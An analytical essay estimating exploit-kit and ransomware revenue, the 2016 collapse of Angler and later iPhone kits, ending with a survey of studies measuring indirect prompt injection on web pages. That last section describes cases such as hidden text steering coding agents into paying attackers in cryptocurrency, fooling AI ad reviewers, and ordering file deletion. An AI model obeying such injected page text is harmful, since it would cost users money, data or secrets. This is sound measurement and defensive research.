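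Figures for other ransomware do not settle the matter, because those for CryptoLocker are inconsistent. The Senate Homeland Security Committee quoted estimates from the Justice Department and the FBI that CryptoLocker infected more than 234,000 computers in less than eight months, that about 1.3% of victims paid, and that the criminals took about $27 million in two months. But 1.3% of 234,000 is about 3,000 people, who would have had to pay almost $9,000 each to reach $27 million. If they had paid $300 each, the total would have been less than $1 million. At that price, $27 million would have required 90,000 payers, or 38% of victims. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or refer to a different group of victims.

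Surveys give much higher rates. SC Magazine's *Paid in the USA* (2017) reports Symantec's finding that 34% of victims worldwide, and 64% of American victims, were willing to pay. CIO Dive (2017) makes a stronger claim about the same research, that more than 60% of Americans hit by ransomware did pay. With a payment rate of 34%, the operator's revenue would be about $400 million a year. The surveys probably overstate the rate among all infected computers, because someone who wiped an old laptop is less likely to be counted as a victim. A gang's server also records researchers' test machines and computers that nobody uses, which lowers the rate calculated from its records.

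The $300 ransom figure is better supported. CIO Dive reports that Symantec put the average ransom demand at $294 in 2015 and $1,077 in 2016. Some victims may have paid a different amount, though, because they negotiated or because the price rose when they paid late.

### Running the sum again

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at Biasini's values. The 20% infection rate is Davis's figure for a kit in good working order.

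| Change | Operator's revenue per year |
|---|---|
| None | $34.3 million |
| 1.3% of victims pay | $15.4 million |
| The ransom is $200 | $22.8 million |
| The kit infects 20% of visitors who receive an exploit | $17.1 million |
| The average server has half as many visitors | $17.1 million |
| The operator has 280 servers | $65.2 million |
| Every infection is ransomware | $55.3 million |

Applying the first three reductions together gives revenue of about $5 million, and applying both increases gives about $105 million. Both extremes are unlikely because each requires several errors in the same direction, but a range of $10 million to $70 million is reasonable for this operator. Multiplying by 12 also assumes that the months were similar. July 2015 was probably better than most, because Angler had just added two Flash zero-days, and the operator's activity at Limestone was lower in August.

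Learning the true payment rate would narrow the range most, because the sources' figures for it differ by a factor of 26. Their figures for the number of servers differ by a factor of about two, so a better count of Angler's infections would help much less.

### Checks from outside

Biasini's numbers imply that one operator infected about 328,000 computers a month with ransomware. Symantec counted far fewer for all criminals together. According to SC Magazine, Symantec counted 23,000 to 35,000 infections in most months between the spring of 2015 and the spring of 2016, with a peak of 56,000 in March. Symantec's 340,000 detections in all of 2015 are about as many as the infections this operator would have caused in one month.

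Symantec could see only computers that ran its products, and those products stopped many attacks before any ransomware arrived, so its count is well below the world total. For both companies to be right, Symantec must have seen less than about a tenth of all ransomware infections, and a much smaller share if other gangs were also busy. That is possible, but the comparison is a reason to think Biasini's figure is too high.

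The price of web traffic also suggests that the revenue was overestimated. At the $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits that Grier and colleagues found in 2012, 90,000 visitors would have cost $72 to $270. The server supposedly earned $19,419 from them, at least 70 times as much. If customers were making that much profit, rival gangs would have bid for the same visitors, and traffic sellers would have had good reason to raise their prices. Prices may well have risen by 2015, and the operator had other costs, such as shares for the developers of the kit and the ransomware, but an overestimate of revenue probably still explains part of the gap.

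### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's figures for ransomware are much lower than Cisco's, and there are two versions of them for 2015. Cisco's infographic reports one version as $24 million extorted and more than 2,400 complaints, and GeekWire, citing the Washington Post, gives it as $24.1 million in losses and 2,453 complaints. The FBI's *2015 Internet Crime Report* lists the same 2,453 complaints but a loss of only $1,620,814, which is $661 per complaint, compared with about $9,800 in the other version.

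The smaller figure is adjusted. Analysts at the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center review every complaint and change the loss when the details do not support the amount claimed, so the $24.1 million is probably the total that victims claimed before this review. The adjustment may make a loss too low if people left out evidence of real costs, but an unadjusted total may include a few enormous claims that nobody checked.

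Neither figure measures what criminals received. Business Insider's *Victims paid more than $24 million to ransomware criminals in 2015* explains that the FBI's loss figure includes the cost of dealing with an attack and the estimated value of lost data. Its headline still presents the whole amount as ransom, as does Cisco's infographic, which uses the word "extorted".

Most victims also never complained. The FBI's *Ransomware Victims Urged to Report Infections to Federal Law Enforcement* lists some reasons: people did not know whom to tell, thought the loss too small, were embarrassed or worried about their business's reputation, or had already solved the problem by paying or restoring a backup. The bureau estimated that only 15% of fraud victims in the United States report the crime. Dividing by 0.15 to correct for this raises $1.6 million to about $11 million, a third of Cisco's $34 million,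 and $24.1 million to about $160 million, almost five times Cisco's figure.

A 15% reporting rate does not fit Cisco's infection figures, however. Biasini's numbers imply 3.9 million ransomware infections a year from one operator. If 34% of those infections were in the United States, the share Symantec reported for 2016, and 15% of the US victims had complained, the FBI would have received about 200,000 complaints, roughly 80 times the number it received for all ransomware. Either far fewer than 15% of victims complained, which is plausible for people who lost little, or there were far fewer infections than Biasini's numbers imply, and probably both are true.

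The same mixture of counts makes the growth of ransomware look extreme. Cisco's infographic follows the $24 million for 2015 with $209 million for the first three months of 2016, which it credits to a CNN Money article about the FBI. According to CoinDesk's *The FBI Received Over 2,600 Ransomware Complaints in 2016* (2017), the complaint center recorded 2,673 complaints and about $2.4 million in losses for all of 2016. Comparing $24 million with $209 million suggests that annualized losses rose about 35-fold, while the number of complaints rose by 9%.

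### Revenue and loss

In the estimate, L is what victims lost, and criminals' revenue is only part of it. Richard Downing, a Justice Department official, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that victims also lost productivity and had to pay for repairs. An FBI notice about CryptoWall also lists legal fees, IT services and credit monitoring for employees and customers.

According to the notice, the FBI received 992 complaints about CryptoWall between April 2014 and June 2015, with losses of more than $18 million, or about $18,100 each. The ransom was typically between $200 and $10,000. Even if every one of these victims had paid $10,000, about 45% of the losses would have been costs other than the ransom. If each had paid $300, that share would have been 98%. People with large losses, especially businesses, were probably more likely to complain, so $18,100 is far too high for an average home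 computer.

Most victims who did not pay still lost something. If each hypothetically lost $50 in time and files, the roughly 3.8 million people a year who did not pay, on Biasini's figures, would have lost $191 million. The others paid $34 million in ransoms, so the total loss would be about $225 million, more than six times the criminals' revenue. The total would be higher if many people paid but did not get their files back, and Symantec found that only 47% of those who paid in 2016 recovered theirs.

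Good describes CryptoWall as an affiliate business, in which the authors took a cut from people who rented the malware and ran their own campaigns, so the revenue was not one person's income. The $34 million would also have had to pay for traffic and, if the operator did not own the kit, for its use. The total loss should also include what the operator's use of stolen credit cards cost Limestone Networks, although the kit infected none of the company's computers.

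## What reduced exploit-kit attacks

Exploit kits were about a tenth as active in the first three months of 2017 as they had been a year earlier, according to *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* by Proofpoint, which sells email security. By then police had arrested Blackhole's author and people thought to be connected with Angler. Cisco had worked with hosting companies to shut down kit servers, browsers had begun to block old plugins, and more ransomware was arriving by email.

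These events would have affected different factors in the estimate. An arrest or a takedown reduces the number of visitors who reach a kit, and a patch reduces the share of those visitors that the kit infects. The dates of the events, and what happened to the other kits afterwards, help show which mattered most.

### How far kit activity fell

Microsoft measured kits by encounter rate, the share of computers running its security software that reported a given threat during a quarter.

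| Kit | July to September 2015 | October to December 2015 | January to March 2016 | April to June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angler | 0.71% | 0.92% | 0.53% | 0.40% |
| RIG | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Neutrino | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Sweet Orange | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

At its peak, Angler reached about one computer in 109 in three months. Microsoft's software also detected attacks on computers that did not have the flaw, so not every encounter was an infection. Microsoft did not count an encounter if security software blocked the page before any plugin loaded, which Internet Explorer 11 made possible.

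The sum of the four rates fell by about half, from 1.21% at the end of 2015 to 0.61% in the spring of 2016. Proofpoint found a much steeper fall of 94% from a peak in January 2016 to May. Part of the difference arises because Microsoft's rates cover whole quarters. If Angler had been as active in April and May as in the first quarter and then stopped, its rate for the second quarter would have been roughly 0.35%, close to the 0.40% that Microsoft measured.

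Proofpoint's other percentages start from different dates. *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016) puts the fall at 96% between early April and June 20, while Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* quotes a 93% fall from January to September. These figures describe the same collapse, so adding or compounding them would be a mistake.

Exploit-kit activity was 65% lower in the third quarter of 2016 than in the second, according to Softpedia's *Locky ransomware accounted for 97 percent of all malicious email attachments*, which covers a Proofpoint report. If activity stayed at about 7% of January's level throughout the third quarter, it averaged 20% in the second. May and June were both far below that, so April must have been at about half of January's level. Proofpoint's data therefore place most of the collapse between April and May, while Microsoft's data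 suggest that it came in June.

### The arrest of Blackhole's author

Police in Russia arrested Paunch on the weekend of October 5 and 6, 2013. Cisco Talos' *Sweet Orange exploit kit was new king* reports that Blackhole was last common on October 9 and then almost disappeared. Crypt.am, the service that encrypted the kit's code, went offline, and the exploits in the copies still running were about a week and a half old.

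The arrest left a large gap. The security company RSA estimated that 75% to 80% of web threats in the previous two years had some link to Blackhole, according to *Hackers move to create next Blackhole after 'Paunch' arrest*. That is far more than the 28% of initial domains that Grier and colleagues attributed to it in 2012. RSA may have counted threats only loosely connected to the kit, but by either estimate no competitor was as large.

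Other kits did not immediately replace Blackhole. Detections of Neutrino, Styx and Nuclear stayed about the same, while detections of Sweet Orange rose by about 214% and then disappeared around October 17. In a post that Information Security Buzz republished, Trend Micro said it had seen no major spam campaign using Blackhole or a similar kit in the two weeks after the arrest.

Lemos (2013) reported in *Blackhole Exploit Services Shut Down After Reported Arrest of Creators* that experts expected little lasting effect on the criminal underground. Over a longer period, they were right. Magnitude had appeared by the end of 2013 and RIG by March 2014, and Angler dominated the market by 2015, which Proofpoint calls the recent peak of kit activity. Microsoft was still detecting Sweet Orange in 2016, so that kit had also come back. Two weeks without activity are therefore poor evidence that a kit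 has gone for good.

Paunch's arrest removed an exploit-kit supplier but did not make anyone's copy of Java safer. Talos found that 98% of the compromises its antivirus products recorded at the time used Java. Anyone who could write or buy a working Java exploit could still attack the same people.

### Cisco's takedown of Angler's servers

In October 2015 Cisco published Biasini's study of Angler and worked with hosting companies to shut down the kit's servers. Nobody was arrested, so the case is a test of what a takedown could do by itself.

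Angler declined at first. In *Exploit kit roundup*, written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online attacks, Duncan reported finding far less of it over about two weeks. But Angler was still active, and within a few days he had seen Angler, Nuclear and RIG deliver the CryptoWall ransomware.

The decline does not show up in the figures for the whole quarter. Angler's encounter rate rose from 0.71% to 0.92%, and encounters with all kits rose by more than a third, according to Help Net Security's *Exploit kits are the greatest danger for Windows users*. If Angler had stopped completely for two of the quarter's 13 weeks, it would have needed to be about 50% more active in the other 11 weeks than it had been in the summer to reach 0.92%.

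Angler might have grown even faster without Cisco's action, and there is no comparison to rule that out. But Cisco had cut off cheap proxies that the operators were used to replacing every day or so, while the people who wrote Angler's exploits and sold its traffic carried on.

RSA led a campaign against RIG's shadowed domains in 2017, according to Zscaler's *Top exploit kit activity roundup spring 2017*. RIG was in decline that year, but the campaign was only one possible reason. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, pointed to the shrinking number of people using browsers that kits could attack and to more active opposition from security companies.

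### Angler's disappearance

Angler infected around 100,000 machines a month in the first five months of 2016, according to Microsoft's review of that year, reposted by Vulners. Biasini's figures for July 2015 work out to about 529,000 infections a month, more than five times as many, from one operator who accounted for only half of Angler's activity. Microsoft sees only some of the world's computers, but the gap is another reason to suspect that Cisco's revenue estimate was too high.

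Researchers saw no Angler activity after June 7, 2016, and news reports linked its disappearance to the arrest in Russia of 50 members of a cybercrime group known as Lurk. Proofpoint treated the link as speculation that month, but a year later it wrote that the arrest of people connected to Angler had "certainly contributed significantly" to the fall in kit activity.

The timing complicates this explanation. Proofpoint saw Neutrino delivering CryptXXX, ransomware that had previously come only through Angler, as early as May 11, and Angler's traffic was falling sharply by mid-May. If Microsoft is right that the Russian group was broken up in June, the arrests can't have started the decline. Some arrests may have happened before the news reports, or Angler's customers may have learned that something was wrong. In April 2016, just as kit traffic began to collapse, a Moscow court also sentenced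 Paunch to seven years in prison, according to Krebs on Security. That could have frightened other kit authors, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

Other criminal projects appeared to shut down at around the same time as Angler. One was Necurs, a network of infected computers that had been sending hundreds of millions of malicious emails a day and went quiet at the end of May. A shortage of exploits would not have stopped an email network. Fear of the police, or arrests of people who worked on several projects, would better explain the timing.

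Customers moved quickly to other kits, but by June 20 the total kit traffic that Proofpoint observed was 96% lower than in early April. Neutrino delivering CryptXXX made up as much as 75% of the remaining traffic, or about 3% of the April total. Two major groups seemed to have suspended their campaigns instead of moving fully to Neutrino.

Neutrino led the market for about three months. It stopped abruptly in September, when its operators reportedly began to serve only selected criminals, and RIG took over its ransomware business, according to Zscaler. By the end of the year, RIG had most of a much smaller market. New kits eventually made up for the loss of Blackhole in 2013, but a year after Angler's decline, kit activity was still at about 10% of its earlier level.

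### Plugins, patches and fresh exploits

Plugin and browser makers made plugins harder for kits to exploit between the two disappearances. From September 2014, Internet Explorer blocked outdated versions of Java by default and urged the user to update. The block resembled click-to-play, a browser setting that runs a plugin only after the user clicks on it. Microsoft credits the block, together with Java's signature rule and Internet Explorer's page check, for the fall in Java exploits. By early 2016, computers encountered each of the common ones at a rate below 0.02%.

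Some of that fall comes from how encounters were counted, because a page blocked by the check never produced a Java encounter. Most of it was probably real, since the kits had dropped Java. But the kits were busiest in late 2015, more than a year after the block began. Flash made up 99.2% of the plugin objects that Microsoft found on malicious pages in that quarter. Making Java harder to attack changed what the kits attacked but did not reduce the number of computers they reached.

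The removal of plugins came too late to explain the collapse. Oracle announced in January 2016 that it would phase out Java's browser plugin in a version due in 2017, and Adobe supported Flash until the end of 2020. Microsoft's Edge browser never supported Java, but few of the kits' victims used Edge. Neither Microsoft's data nor Proofpoint's separates browsers that had click-to-play from those that did not, so the effect of click-to-play alone is unknown.

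Adobe had also made Flash harder to exploit, partly by adopting Control Flow Guard, a Windows 10 defence that helps stop attackers from using corrupted memory to take control of a program. In April 2016 the Magnitude kit attacked a Flash flaw five days before Adobe patched it, but the exploit worked only on older versions because newer ones already had stronger defences. Microsoft found fewer zero-day exploits for Flash in the first half of 2016 than in comparable periods of 2015, and kit authors were slower to adopt them.

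Microsoft's review of 2016 lists the main exploits that kits used that year. The intervals in the last column follow from its dates.

| Flaw | Program | Patch released | First seen in a kit | Days after patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2014-6332 | Internet Explorer | November 11, 2014 | November 19, 2014 | 8 |
| CVE-2015-8651 | Flash | December 28, 2015 | December 28, 2015 | 0 |
| CVE-2016-1019 | Flash | April 7, 2016 | April 2, 2016 | 5 days before |
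| CVE-2016-4117 | Flash | May 12, 2016 | May 21, 2016 | 9 |
| CVE-2016-0189 | Internet Explorer | May 10, 2016 | July 14, 2016 | 65 |

Kits received new exploits on April 2 and May 21, during the collapse, so the later shortage of exploits cannot have started it. The exploit that appeared in July had already been used in a small attack in South Korea, and it was added to kits only after other researchers had published working code. By May 12, 2017, a year had passed since the last patch for any flaw that kits used, and Proofpoint concluded that virtually any computer fully updated within that year was safe from commercial kits.

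Exploit kits infected fewer visitors as their exploits aged, and Kaspersky's 2012 figures for Java allow a rough estimate of the drop. They imply that the share of users with an unpatched flaw took about seven months to halve. At that rate, about 30% would still have the flaw a year after the patch, so a kit that added no new exploits in that year would infect less than a third as many visitors. Patches for Chrome and other browsers spread much faster, so the real drop was probably larger.

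On Cisco's figures, however, even that would have left the kits' customers with a profit, because each ransomware infection earned $8.70 on average. At 2012 prices for traffic and kit rental, an infection would have cost only about 3 to 13 cents even if a kit infected just 3% of visitors. Either those figures are badly wrong for 2016, or kits could still have been profitable but nobody capable was offering a good one. The exit of Angler's operators would explain the second possibility better than patching alone would.

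The locations of exploit-kit attacks provide some independent evidence that patching helped reduce them. Angler had concentrated on wealthier countries. In the spring of 2016, 2.7% of Canadian computers in Microsoft's data encountered it, nearly seven times the worldwide rate. After the collapse, Magnitude was attacking mainly Southeast Asia, and a small variant of Neutrino was mostly confined to South Korea and Taiwan. Proofpoint noted that many kits did better where pirated software was common, because unlicensed copies of Windows did not get regular updates. Arrests alone would not explain why the surviving kits' operators avoided the wealthier countries that Angler had targeted.

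As people moved to Windows 10, encounter rates could also fall faster than the number of active kits. Microsoft reported in 2017 that kits often did not show their landing pages to computers running Windows 10 or Edge, because the kits were unlikely to infect them and might be detected. Edge runs web pages in a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over the browser still needs a way out to the rest of the computer.

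The timing suggests that kit traffic collapsed so quickly because the trade lost one dominant supplier. Patches spread over months and cannot have removed more than 90% of the traffic between January and May, but the loss of that supplier could have removed most of it in weeks. The trade probably failed to recover because attacks had become harder. It had survived the loss of a dominant supplier in 2013, when Java was easy to attack, but by 2016 a newcomer needed better exploits than most authors could find and had fewer outdated machines to use them on.

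The data can't fully separate the effect of arrests from that of better software security. Only two dominant kits disappeared, and by the time the second did, Flash defences, browser updates, Windows 10 and the threat of prison had all changed together. Angler's operators may even have quit because their exploits were running out, in which case the two explanations overlap.

### Where the ransomware went

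If criminals switched to another way of infecting people, the fall in kit activity is weak evidence that victims suffered less harm. The best evidence for a switch is a rise in malicious email. Proofpoint found that the number of malicious messages rose by 230% from the first quarter of 2016 to the second, mainly because of JavaScript attachments, which infect a computer when the recipient opens them. Kit traffic was collapsing in the second quarter.

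The switch from exploit kits to email was not simple. Necurs went silent at almost the same time as Angler, and both malicious email and exploit-kit activity were low in June 2016. If Angler's customers had been moving their spending to email, malicious email should have grown that month.

By the third quarter, malicious email had recovered but exploit kits had not. Locky ransomware made up 97% of malicious attachments, according to a Softpedia headline. Locky had previously spread through both the Neutrino kit and email, and Microsoft saw more and more of it arrive by email as Neutrino declined. In December 2016, the people distributing Cerber were using the RIG kit and a spam campaign at the same time. A ransomware gang using both channels could send more through one when the other weakened. Malwarebytes' *Exploit kits* (2017) reports that by March 2017 infections from kits were low compared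 with those from malicious spam, and attributes this partly to a lack of fresh and reliable exploits.

Attackers who used social engineering, which means tricking a person into opening or installing something, did not need a software flaw to deliver malware. Proofpoint judged in 2017 that tricking people had recently proved far more effective than attacking their browsers, and it saw some kits adopt such tricks too. One example is the fake update page, which offers malware as a new version of a browser or plugin. The closest thing Microsoft measured was FakeCall, a set of web pages that claimed the visitor's computer was infected and offered help for a fee. FakeCall and Angler were the two most common malware families in the United States in the first half of 2016, so FakeCall was already widespread while kits were still busy, and it did not clearly replace them.

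There is less evidence about stolen passwords. The Petya ransomware of 2017 used stolen credentials to spread between computers on the same network, including to fully patched ones. In March 2017, Microsoft's browsers showed 13 warnings per million page views about known phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords and other details. Telling whether criminals had moved to phishing would require a figure from the years when kits were common.

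Total ransomware crime did not fall with the kits. The FBI received 9% more ransomware complaints in 2016 than in 2015, even though kit traffic had fallen by more than 90% by the autumn of 2016. Complaints are a small and biased sample, but if kits had still been the main source of infections, a drop that large should have shown up in them. Multiplying the fall in kit traffic by the cost of each infection would therefore greatly overstate how much money victims saved.

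### The kits that remained

In March 2017 Malwarebytes found four kits worth reviewing: RIG, Sundown, Neutrino and Magnitude. They still worked on people who had not updated their software. Four of the leading kits of 2016 had used the same Flash flaw, which Adobe had patched in December 2015. A long Magnitude campaign in Southeast Asia used advertisements for gambling-like investments, games, pornography and fake shops, which all led to the Cerber ransomware. Cerber was the most common ransomware in Microsoft's data for the first quarter of 2017, and it often came through RIG and Magnitude. A small kit could therefore still support a leading ransomware business, at least while the gang also used email.

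Some developers kept improving their kits. Sundown began hiding its exploit code inside images in late 2016, and in the first days of 2017 it added an attack on Edge, the first that Microsoft had seen in a kit. The attack didn't work against most users, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw a couple of months earlier and Edge updated itself. Astrum, a kit that attackers had used in very large advertising campaigns, added new ways of filtering out researchers in 2017. Recorded Future found that the number of new kits still continued to fall through 2018.

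### Second-hand iPhone exploits

In 2025 an exploit kit was again used against large numbers of ordinary people, this time on iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit with 23 exploits, which its developers combined into five chains, each a series of exploits that takes an attacker from a web page to control of the phone. Like the older kits, Coruna examined each visitor's device and picked a matching exploit. It worked on iOS versions from 13.0, released in 2019, to 17.2.1, from December 2023.

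Coruna passed through at least three groups in a year. In February 2025 Google found a surveillance vendor's customer using parts of it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group put it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users from one location. At the end of the year, Google found it on a very large set of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, which attacked iPhone users wherever they were. The malware searched phones for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets and had modules aimed at 18 apps, most of them wallets. Google does not know how the kit changed hands, but suspects an active market for second-hand zero-day exploits.

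Exploits had moved the same way from Paunch's expensive kit, Cool, to the cheaper Blackhole, but this time they started with governments' suppliers and moved much more slowly. Apple had fixed the newest browser flaw in Coruna in January 2024, about 23 months before Google found the kit on the fake financial sites, so the mass campaign could reach only people who had gone nearly two years without a major update.

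The number of victims is uncertain. *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* (Underhill, 2026) gives no figure more precise than the "thousands" in its title. *Google Details 'Coruna' iPhone Exploit Kit*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle News, quotes an estimate of roughly 42,000 devices from the mobile security company iVerify. Even if that is right, Coruna infected fewer than half as many devices in total as Angler did in a typical month of early 2016. The difference in money lost could be smaller, though, because a stolen cryptocurrency wallet may be worth much more than an encrypted home computer.

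DarkSword, a newer exploit chain, has spread in the same way but has not so far become a tool for mass crime. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) found several groups using it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine from November 2025. It exploited six flaws, some of them zero-days, to attack iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Apple had fixed all six by the release of iOS 26.3. DarkSword's users included customers of a Turkish surveillance company and the Russian group that had earlier used Coruna.

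The groups using DarkSword did not all have the same version. One group's program for loading the exploits was faulty and sent the iOS 18.7 attack to every phone, whichever version of iOS it ran. The Russian group's copy chose the right attack for each phone but could not attack iOS 18.7, although other groups had been doing so before the Russian group started. Blackhole's renters would not have differed like this, because they all received an update as soon as Paunch released it. DarkSword's users more likely received separate copies and maintained them on their own. One arrest is therefore less likely to stop them all, but one author's new exploit also does not reach every attacker at once.

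## Measuring attacks on AI agents that read the web

An exploit kit worked only if the visitor's software had a flaw it could exploit. Indirect prompt injection does not depend on that kind of flaw, because the attacker only has to put instructions in a page that an AI agent reads. Several teams have now searched the web for such pages. Their results provide data for some parts of the estimate used for drive-by downloads, but very little for others.

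### How page text becomes an instruction

An agent runs on a language model, a program that takes a sequence of text and produces a likely continuation. The agent's software assembles that sequence from the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any page the agent opens. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a hotel's website, where the owner has hidden a sentence telling AI systems to recommend the hotel. The model receives the request and the hidden sentence in the same sequence and has to infer from wording and position which one to obey.

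*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) and Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* both trace these attacks to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks fail more often by labeling page text as untrusted and training models to give it less weight. But the outcome still depends on how the model interprets each text, so developers have no equivalent of the patch that made a Java flaw harmless on every updated machine.

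For agents, P in the estimate is the number of pages with injected instructions, and V is the number of times an agent reads one. I is the number of times the agent follows the instructions, so I / V is the compliance rate. The loss each time, L / I, depends on what the agent can do. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the security company Forcepoint, rates an agent that only summarises pages as low-risk and one that can send email, run commands or make payments as high-impact. Many injected instructions would cause the user almost no loss even if every agent followed them, because they were meant only to produce an odd reply.

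### Searching 1.2 billion pages for known phrases

Khodayari et al. searched for injected instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They built a list of 3,963 search phrases by collecting phrases from earlier attacks and research and swapping in synonyms.

The search produced 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then judged whether each text was addressed to an AI system or only discussed such attacks, assessing some similar cases in groups. They confirmed that 12,075 (43%) were addressed to an AI system. The rest were harmless text such as tutorials, code examples and news articles.

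The team also queried Censys and Shodan, which catalogue machines connected to the internet, and confirmed another 3,312 instances. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The paper's summary gives these totals alongside the 1.2 billion URLs, but only 9,676 of the pages came from Common Crawl. The rate for the archive is therefore about 8 pages per million, or one in 124,000, and using all 11,722 pages would overstate it by 21%. Using the combined total for hosts would overstate the archive's rate much more, because only 285 of the 2,042 hosts came from Common Crawl.

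A few sites and a few texts account for most of the instances. The researchers sorted the instructions into 363 templates, and 54 covered 95% of the instances. One host had 2,180 instances, about 14% of the total. One template, which told AI systems to send users to a particular website, appeared 1,262 times, all on a single host. As with the gaming sites in the 2005 spyware scan, adding or removing one large site could change the count noticeably.

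Half of the instances (7,887) were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser does not display. These instructions can affect an agent only if its software passes the headers to the model, so the number of instances overstates the number of pages that could influence a typical agent.

The researchers also looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93.1% already had injected instructions three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier. By contrast, the domains that served exploits in 2012 lasted a median of 2.5 hours.

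That contrast exaggerates how long injected text stays up, because a single crawl is much more likely to catch text that stays up for a year than text that stays up for an afternoon. When the team reopened pages in January 2026, about three months after the crawl, about 34% of the instructions in the pages' HTML elements were gone, often because a listing had expired or a form had changed. A scan like this would tend to miss short-lived attacks, which mattered most in the drive-by trade.

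### What the authors of the instructions wanted

The next table gives the researchers' classification. One instance can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim of the text | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
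| Replace the AI system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a person, product or website | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of the first group told AI systems to produce random numbers, endless repetition or other nonsense. Khodayari and his co-authors class this as offensive, but a site owner trying to spoil the data of companies that copy the site without permission might call it self-defence. Site operators had placed about 80% of all the instances, whereas drive-by attackers mostly used hacked sites, because those already had visitors.

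The closest equivalents to malware were instructions to run a destructive command (157 instances) or to hand over secrets (13). Together they made up at most 1.1% of the instances and appeared on at most 151 pages, or about one in 8 million of the pages searched. They were often crude, such as commands to delete a database that few agents could reach.

A search for web text meant to change AI agents' behaviour can find protective notices as well as attacks. For example, an article by Unit 42, a security company's research team, begins with a notice telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. Researchers have to decide whether to count such notices.

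### Google's scan and the 32% rise

In April 2026 Google published a similar search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, had the Gemini model judge whether each text looked out of place on its page, and then reviewed the results themselves. They found pranks, harmless guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that sent an endless stream of text. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and some would have deleted the files on the user's computer.

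Google described these attempts as unsophisticated. It did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet put that research to use at scale. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares Google's study with Forcepoint's, reports that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

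The number of malicious cases Google found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would triple in a year. But Google gave no counts. If it found 20 malicious pages in November, the rise was about six pages, which could easily be chance. For chance to be an unlikely explanation, the first scan would have needed to find roughly 90 malicious pages, each by a different author. One operator copying the same text across a large site could also produce a rise of that size.

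Common Crawl leaves out most social media and sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. Google has seen injected instructions on social media but left them for another study. Google's figures and those of Khodayari's team therefore describe the same part of the web, so their shared finding of low sophistication is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent samples.

### Sightings by security companies

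Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler have published examples of these attacks from live websites, but their reports do not measure how common the attacks are. All three sell protection against such attacks, so they gain when readers think the danger is large.

Unit 42's March 2026 report describes 12 cases from data the company collects. One, a scam advertisement for military glasses, contained hidden text designed to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 called it the first reported real-world case of its kind, but knew of no confirmed success against a working ad checker.

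The company reports that 28.6% of the instructions it saw were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data, and 9.5% to bypass AI content moderation. It does not give the total, but these shares are almost exactly 6, 3 and 2 out of 21, so they may rest on as few as 21 cases. The severity ratings are also limited because Unit 42 based them on what the instructions' writer intended, not on what any AI system did. It rated a visible footer note on a personal website as critical because the note was meant to obtain sensitive information.

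Sewani searched for four common phrases and described ten sites. One of them, with a hidden request for a $5,000 PayPal payment, is also among Unit 42's 12 cases, so adding the two lists would count it twice. Another had an instruction for AI systems to send users to the site itself. Khodayari's team found a matching instruction 1,262 times on one host, which may well be the same site. A study could count that host as one case or as 1,262, depending on whether it counts hosts or occurrences of the instruction.

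Sewani took the reuse of text across several domains as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and his co-authors saw even more reuse but did not regard their data as evidence of coordination. People who want to annoy AI crawlers can copy a line they have seen elsewhere.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two clearly criminal campaigns that Zscaler reported. In one, a fake documentation page for a Python library told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then guided them through a cryptocurrency payment to the attacker. The other used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling agents that the copy was the real site. Both groups manipulated search results so that agents would find their pages. According to SecurityWeek, the first attacker also used 10 GitHub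 repositories that linked to several similar websites.

These two campaigns look much more like the trade in drive-by attacks than most of the text in Common Crawl does. The criminals had a way to get paid and tried to attract visitors. The fake documentation site also tried to cheat human programmers, so the criminals behind it did not have to rely only on agents for income.

### How many agents read the pages

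V is the weakest part of the estimate, because none of these studies measured how often agents opened the pages it found. The only clue to how popular those pages are is that Khodayari's team found lower rates among the 10,000 most visited sites and the highest rates among sites ranked between 100,000 and a million. Malicious advertisements, by contrast, had reached people through popular sites.

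*Prompt Injection Experiment* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an attempt to observe agents' visits from the website's side. For 11 days, Monperrus kept instructions on his own website, in white type one pixel high, telling agents to open a particular web address and include their own name. He logged 48 outside requests. Of these, 11 carried a code identifying one of his hidden texts, and none carried both a code and a real name.

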